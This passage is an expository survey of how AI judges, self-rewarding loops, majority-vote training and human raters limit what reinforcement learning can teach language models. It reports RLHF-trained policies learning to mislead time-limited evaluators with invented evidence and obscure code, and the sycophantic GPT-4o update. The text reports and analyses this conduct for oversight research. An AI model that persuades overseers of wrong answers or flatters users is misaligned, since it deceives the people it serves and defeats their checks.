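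Transfer depended strongly on which model was the judge. When the judge and the policy came from the same starting model, the average effect on the odds was about 3%. With a judge of similar size from the other model family, it was about 0.4% and not distinguishable from zero. Family alone doesn't explain the difference, because 8-billion-parameter judges from the policy's own family also produced no detectable transfer. The other judges' scores also reflected their preferences, but those judges favored different strings, and this did not move the policy's preferences in the same way. The risk is therefore clearest when a model learns from a copy of itself.

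## Models that judge their own answers

Yue and Vance's policies learned when to abstain about as well from their own majority vote as from an answer key. The majority vote contained no information that the starting model didn't already have. When a model judges its own answers, training can't give it new information about the task, so any gain has to come from making better use of what it already knows.

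### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made this idea popular. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model samples four answers to each.
2. The current model grades each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. It does this three times, and the experimenters average the grades.
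3. The answer with the highest grade becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest grade the rejected one. Prompts where these grades are equal drop out.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

GPT-4 compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 chat prompts.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Average answer length (characters) |
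|---|---|---|---|
| After the human-written examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model improved at both writing and judging answers, but most of its improvement in judging came from grading examples provided by people. Without those examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised agreement by nearly 14 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training added 3 more.

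The answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the higher win rate. In a small blind comparison, their own judgments agreed overall with GPT-4's. The model improved less at mathematics and reasoning than at writing and general knowledge, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

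### Training the judge as well

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* did not train the model's judging directly after the first stage. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds this training. The model grades each answer 11 times, then compares its gradings of the same answer and picks the one it judges more accurate. DPO then trains the model on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of answers.

The method also counteracts length bias by using the shortest of the similarly high-graded answers as the preferred answer. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge.

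There is also little evidence that the judge improved much. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. When comparing two gradings with different scores, the model initially chose the higher score 63% of the time, but this rose to 98% after one round of training. The average grade it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The experimenters trained the judging only in the first two rounds.

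Other self-judging loops also soon stopped improving. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that length-adjusted win rates fell in the third round, both with a prompted judge and with the reward implied by the model's own DPO training. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model could gain from its own verdicts before any training. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the judge's scores, minus their accuracy beforehand. For an accept-or-reject judge and a single prompt, this gap equals the gain implied by Mukherjee and colleagues' result, $a(1-a)J/q$.

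Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Then 51.6% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 11.6 points over the model's original accuracy. Song and colleagues also divide this gap by the room for improvement, here 60 points, to get a relative gap of 0.19. With some ways of asking the model to judge its answers, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Very small models had almost no gap, even on problems they could sometimes solve.

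The gap also depends heavily on the task. On factual questions, it was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. If a model has learned a wrong date, it can check its answer only against that same wrong information.

In Sudoku, by contrast, a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but this helps only if the model can carry out the check. On four-by-four puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from filtering answers by its own verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles without filtering, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points.

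When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones.

Some of the measured improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from judging. This is why the two smaller models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap could explain.

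### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain these gains as sharpening toward the responses that the model itself rates most highly. In the simplest version, the rating is the log probability that the starting model gives a response. With this reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact KL-penalized solution becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\beta}$, so

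$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model gives one response 40% of the time and six others 10% of the time each. With $\beta=1$, training squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the most common response to 73%. With $\beta=0.5$ it reaches 91%, and with $\beta=0.25$ it reaches 99.4%, but the ranking of the responses by probability never changes.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop in which each response's reward is its log probability under the current model, so each round sharpens the result of the last. In the example above, two rounds at $\beta=1$ raise the probability of the most common response to 98%.

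A language model can need training to give its most probable response because it writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token doesn't always lead to that response. For example, a model might begin with approach A 60% of the time and then split evenly between two solutions, giving each a probability of 30%. If it begins with approach B the other 40% of the time and then writes the same solution 90% of the time, that solution has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to approach A and misses this more probable solution.

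Huang and colleagues point out that finding the most probable response can be computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. They therefore sampled 50 responses and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this method was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning models on responses chosen this way also improved accuracy.

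Having a model judge its own answers works only if its probable responses tend to be right and it produces right ones often enough to find. Huang and colleagues prove that a method that filters samples needs the starting model to give its best responses enough probability. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement.

### When the most common answer is wrong

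A developer can also sharpen a model by majority vote, sampling many solutions to a problem and giving a reward of 1 to each one whose final answer matches the most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the KL-penalized optimum, training on this reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table applies this update repeatedly at $\beta=1$, starting from a 40% share for the most common answer. The last column assumes that the most common answer is wrong and that the right answer starts at 35%.

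| Rounds | Share of the most common answer | Accuracy if it is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 64.4% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.6% |

The reward rises identically in both cases, so a developer without the correct answer can't tell them apart.

Taking more votes doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from sampling error, where the vote misses the model's most common answer by chance. On a question with two possible answers, if a model is right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right about 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% with 101. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority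 answer is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 2% with 101.

Wang and colleagues train more cautiously where the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the best competitor in 24 of 30 settings. They don't try to correct wrong majorities, which generally can't be identified without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts only strong majorities as positive labels, but a strong majority can be wrong. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one study found that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

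If sharpening on one problem did not affect the others, full sharpening would make a model's accuracy equal to the share of problems on which its most common answer was right at the start.

### Gains beyond the starting model's vote

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got past that limit with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers and takes a new majority vote each time the model samples solutions.

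| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% |

On AMC, another mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority vote's accuracy before training. The vote improved during training, so the model learned from increasingly accurate labels. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as one trained on the test questions with their answers.

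The policy clearly surpassed its initial training signal, but some of the improvement probably wasn't in mathematical ability. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36% of the medium ones. Training on the easiest problems raised accuracy on them to 71% and made the solutions 73% shorter. This suggests that the model could already work out many of the answers, but its solutions rambled or didn't present the answer properly. Random rewards also produced large gains on MATH-500 in the same model family. The gains in Llama models are harder to explain this way.

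Zuo and colleagues also give an explanation based on reward accuracy, which seems incomplete. On AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most failed to match even a wrong label, and so correctly earned zero. However, rewards can be mostly correct and still favor a wrong answer. Suppose the majority answer is wrong with a 17% share, the right answer has 10%, and the rest are other wrong answers. Then 73% of the rewards are correct, but the judge rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.19 and training pushes the policy toward the wrong majority answer.

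A better explanation is that learning carries over between problems. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. But when they trained it on six problems where the reward mostly favored wrong solutions, it began to solve two other problems it had got wrong before.

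They also trained the model by majority vote on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on two competition benchmarks still rose. The model couldn't have learned the right answers from these labels. More likely, sharpening strengthened general habits, which helped on problems where the model's most confident answer was right.

### Collapse

The improvement doesn't last with more problems and longer training. He et al. compared five rewards based on votes or confidence, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Of the many settings they tried, even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

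The form of collapse depended on the reward:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and a measure of how far each token's probabilities are from uniform declined more gradually.

So the length bias of a self-judging model can go in either direction.

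Training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed much closer to its starting point. He and colleagues suggest that this model learned a few specific answers without changing its general behavior, which would explain why training on a small test set is relatively safe.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to interactions between problems. If reinforcing an answer to one problem also makes that answer more likely on other problems, it can win votes there that it would otherwise have lost. In the paper's label-free training experiments, removing a component shared across problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, but in a neural network another shared pattern could take its place. Collapse became more likely with more training problems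 and a less confident starting model, and sufficiently confident starting models never collapsed.

Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. *Checking the Checkers* cites results from three models that, after training on self-generated rewards, could no longer solve 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while their first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. This is a clear case of sharpening, in which models become more reliable on problems they could usually solve and stop solving those they solved occasionally.

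Collapse can still help predict which models will gain more from training with true answers. He and colleagues compared seven models and found that those that took longer to collapse also gained more from that training. Measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth of the tokens used in the full training and needed no labels.

A little outside information can prevent collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check solutions, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't automatically win. *Checking the Checkers* describes another study, in which a method that required a Lean proof of the majority answer averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on known answers. Supplying true labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the experimenters chose the problems carefully.

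A model may be able to check its own answers if the checking procedure is simple enough. He et al. trained Qwen models on the Countdown number puzzle using the models' own verdicts on whether each solution worked. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit them, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, and Simonds et al. had similar trouble with prompts on the same puzzle.

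### Labels chosen for coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different kind of self-judgment. Their method searches for a set of labels, favoring sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

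For judging truthfulness, checking school math solutions and comparing chatbot answers, this method worked about as well as training on the benchmarks' own labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. It was also about 80% accurate at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, compared with about 60% for people. The researchers then used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model and the assistant both did better than versions trained with human supervision.

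Human labels can therefore be worse than no labels if the model already represents the task clearly. But when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model distinguished that preference from others.

Coherence doesn't guarantee truth, either. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a deceived person's answers would also be consistent with one another, so a search for coherent labels could find those answers instead of the honest ones. The experiments used tasks where the model's most natural concept was evidently close to the one the researchers wanted.

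### Preference for one's own work

Models also tend to rate their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own solutions from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

If a model adds the same bonus to the score of each of its own answers, the bonus does no direct harm when the model compares only those answers, because it cancels in both GRPO and DPO. It does harm indirectly if most answers get full marks, because they then tie. The bonus is a more serious problem when the model compares its own work with someone else's, since training could then teach it to reject better answers.

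More capable models still have this problem. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. They may have been biased toward their own output, or they may have missed what made the human work better. Either way, a model trained on its own judgments of such tasks would be rewarded for work worse than what people had already produced.

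## Human judges and deployed systems

Human raters don't share a model's bias toward its own outputs, but they often disagree with each other. They also make some of the same mistakes, which is a bigger problem for training than their disagreements.

### How often raters agree

Three influential papers on RLHF reported how often their raters agreed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described an early assistant from Anthropic.

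| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with hired labelers | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers who supplied the training data, with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | A separate group of labelers, with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% |

Experts with hours to spend don't do much better. Leike gives the example of the NeurIPS conference, where separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions. Because the conference rejects most papers, much of that agreement could arise by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that, in the same experiments, about half of the accepted papers would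 have been rejected if the process had been run again.

### What averaging can do

A reward model can be more reliable than the people whose choices it learned from. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an accurate summary to one that leaves out an important detail. A majority of 11 raters would then pick the accurate summary 92% of the time. Reward models are usually trained on only one judgment per pair, but the training data may include thousands of pairs that differ in this way. If the model can represent the omission, it can learn the raters' overall preference and give the accurate summary a higher score every time.

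That reward model would match the majority verdict on every such pair but only 70% of the individual verdicts in a test set. So a reward model whose accuracy seems mediocre may have little left to learn from its raters.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how much better a model could get at matching raters' verdicts. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if raters split 84% to 16% on every pair of answers, or if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect model of the majority would match 84% of individual verdicts in the first case but only 73% in the second.

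InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labelers they learned from and 70% of those made by new labelers, which is about as well as another labeler would do. Stiennon and colleagues found that their largest reward model approached the accuracy of a single person. Later reward models may be more accurate. *The RLHF Advantage* (Rickard, 2023) quotes Meta's report that Llama 2's reward models were still improving with more data and larger size.

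### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging raters' verdicts removes disagreement but keeps any mistake that most raters make. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite evidence that people overlook subtle errors and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on more of these verdicts will learn the same biases more precisely.

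Their programming experiment gives an idea of how much raters' mistakes overlap. People judged whether programs were correct, and the experimenters checked these verdicts against a full set of unit tests. One person's verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the test results but at 0.63 with another person's. If the raters shared only their knowledge of the truth, the correlation between them would be only $0.49^2$, or 0.24.

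These figures also imply a limit on averaging. If every rater has a correlation of $c$ with the truth and every pair of raters has a correlation of $\rho$, the average verdict of $n$ raters has a correlation with the truth of

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

With the measured values, three raters reach 0.56, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.62. With $\rho=0.24$, an unlimited number would reach 1. People's verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed its two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct, which suggests that most of the raters were responding to whether the program handled simple cases.

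### Early claims that models surpassed people

The summarization study was the first prominent case in which RLHF on a language model produced text that people preferred to human writing. Stiennon and colleagues used the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts as references. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to these references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage but not most of it.

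This is good evidence that preference training can improve a policy beyond the average quality of the demonstrations it started from. It doesn't show that the policy's answers were better than every answer in the training data, since the references were of mixed quality and the comparisons also included summaries by models. The study also can't show that the policy was right more often than its judges, or that it improved in ways they couldn't see, because it measured success by human preference. When the experimenters optimized too hard against the reward model, people liked the summaries less, an early example of overoptimization.

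Meta's claim about Llama 2 uses "better" in the first sense, doing the task better than the judge could. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, argue that a model trained to imitate annotators also learns from their poor examples, and that the best annotator's writing limits how good the model can get. Comparing answers avoids this limit because people can recognize a better answer than they could write, just as they can appreciate art they couldn't make.

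In the passage Rickard quotes, Meta's researchers only "posit" that RLHF is behind the models' superior writing. They didn't run an experiment to separate the effect of RLHF from that of pretraining. The claim is plausible, but it implies only that annotators could recognize writing better than their own.

### Teaching a model to convince people

Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy's ratings from judges can improve when its performance on the task does not. They used questions with known answers and gave the judges too little time. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. A policy based on Llama 2 7B chose one of two answers and argued for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which averages 34 unit tests per problem. For these, the policy was based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B.

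The experimenters trained the policies with three rewards:

- For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same kind of question.
- A second reward model for reading learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests. A pilot study had found that people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program before making up their minds.

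Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer to each question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could see the whole passage, and the students could run the program on their own tests. Neither group knew which model had written the answer, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Each model answered 250 questions per task.

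| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| True accuracy | Little change | −1.8 points | Little change |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

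On the reading task, about half the policy's answers were right, so $J$ is roughly one minus twice the readers' error rate. $J$ fell from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward, and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one, where the readers did worse than chance.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model as the original. They used the full three minutes for both, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Yet between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

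On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so people relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed four of those tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

In a smaller control experiment, the policies trained on true correctness instead. Their accuracy rose, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to have caused most of the effect.

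### Was the judge given a fair chance?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and raised the main objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think this experiment greatly exaggerates how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

In the reading task, the code cut the story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

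They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little. Its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, however. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the decline in accuracy also depended on something else in the original setup.

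The original study's first author defended omitting the story by arguing that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. But those judges could check arguments in other ways, and the paper didn't mention the restriction, so it's hard to call this standard RLHF.

The criticism doesn't refute all of the findings. People accepted far more wrong answers after training, and the rerun had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the better policy's remaining mistakes would fool them. The control experiment also poses a problem for the criticism. Accuracy on reading questions rose with true rewards, and if that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn something about the right answers from them.

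The programming result is more convincing, although the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. The reward did contain some information about correctness, and the experimenters had copied its main weakness from real evaluators, who tried only a few easy tests. Training on a reward with that weakness made people's judgments worse.

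The reading experiment without the story demonstrates the ceiling argument fairly cleanly. The judge could tell persuasive arguments from clumsy ones but not right answers from wrong ones, so the policy became more persuasive. In the rerun, a general reward model with the right information was good enough to raise accuracy by 23 points.

### The GPT-4o update

Paid annotators and users give feedback for different reasons, and users may reward what they enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

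According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

A simple example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs score it 0.8 higher. If the thumbs have a weight of 10% in the total, the frank answer wins by 0.37. If they have a weight of 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.15. The behavior that training favors reverses once the weight passes about 38%, even though neither signal has changed. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

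OpenAI's test results before the release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But the measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could easily miss the same problems as the new reward. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

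People could therefore recognize the problem, and some did before the release, but their judgment had too little influence on the reward and on the decision to release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of a single reply can't capture how a person who enjoys one flattering reply may be tired of them by the tenth.

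The episode shows that feedback from real users can steer a deployed model toward behavior its developers didn't want. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Checkable and open-ended work

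If judges limit training, models should improve faster on work that a program can check than on work that needs human judgment. Recent evaluations broadly fit this prediction. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

One of their main examples is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

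The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two questions. But over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and they made many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. So at least some of the time, an AI judge identified what was wrong and the agent still couldn't fix it. This points more to agents that lacked ability, or training in using feedback, than to a judge that couldn't tell good research from bad.

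The evaluation nonprofit METR reported a similar gap in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, as measured by how long the tasks take people. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

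Models seem to be getting better at open-ended work too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI failed every task when one of Epoch AI's researchers first tried to automate his own job. They later tested models on a wider set of the staff's regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show how fast models are improving. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in later tests, even the two models that top Epoch AI's index of benchmarks fell short of the organization's standard for employees.

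### Why deployed systems can't isolate the reward

If a model does worse on open-ended tasks than on code and mathematics, the judge isn't necessarily the cause. Open-ended tasks often take longer, require more context and have stricter graders. Code and mathematics are well represented in pretraining data, and developers may have spent more on training for them because success is easy to measure. Improvements from one model to the next are also hard to attribute, because the pretraining, data, reward and training method can all change together, and companies rarely publish enough to separate their effects. A higher score on open-ended work therefore isn't evidence that a policy has surpassed its judges.

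A cleaner test would start from one model, keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed, and change only the judge. The control experiment with true rewards came close to this. Developers could run such comparisons on their own systems, but they would need a measure of quality better than either judge.

For work that people can't evaluate reliably, there is often no such measure, and human grades may even rank the worse model higher. Suppose graders are right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A model that gives the same answers as the graders, including their mistakes, agrees with them every time. A model that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, agrees with them only 77% of the time. Anyone who treated the graders' verdicts as the truth would prefer the first model, and would mark the second model wrong wherever it was right and the graders were not.

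Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the judges to three minutes, enough to read perhaps a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage. The people who determined the right answers had no time limit. Researchers can use this method wherever extra time, expertise or tools reveal the right answer. But a person short of time might make different mistakes from an expert facing a problem nobody knows how to check, and no experiment of this kind can measure the expert's mistakes until someone finds the right answers.
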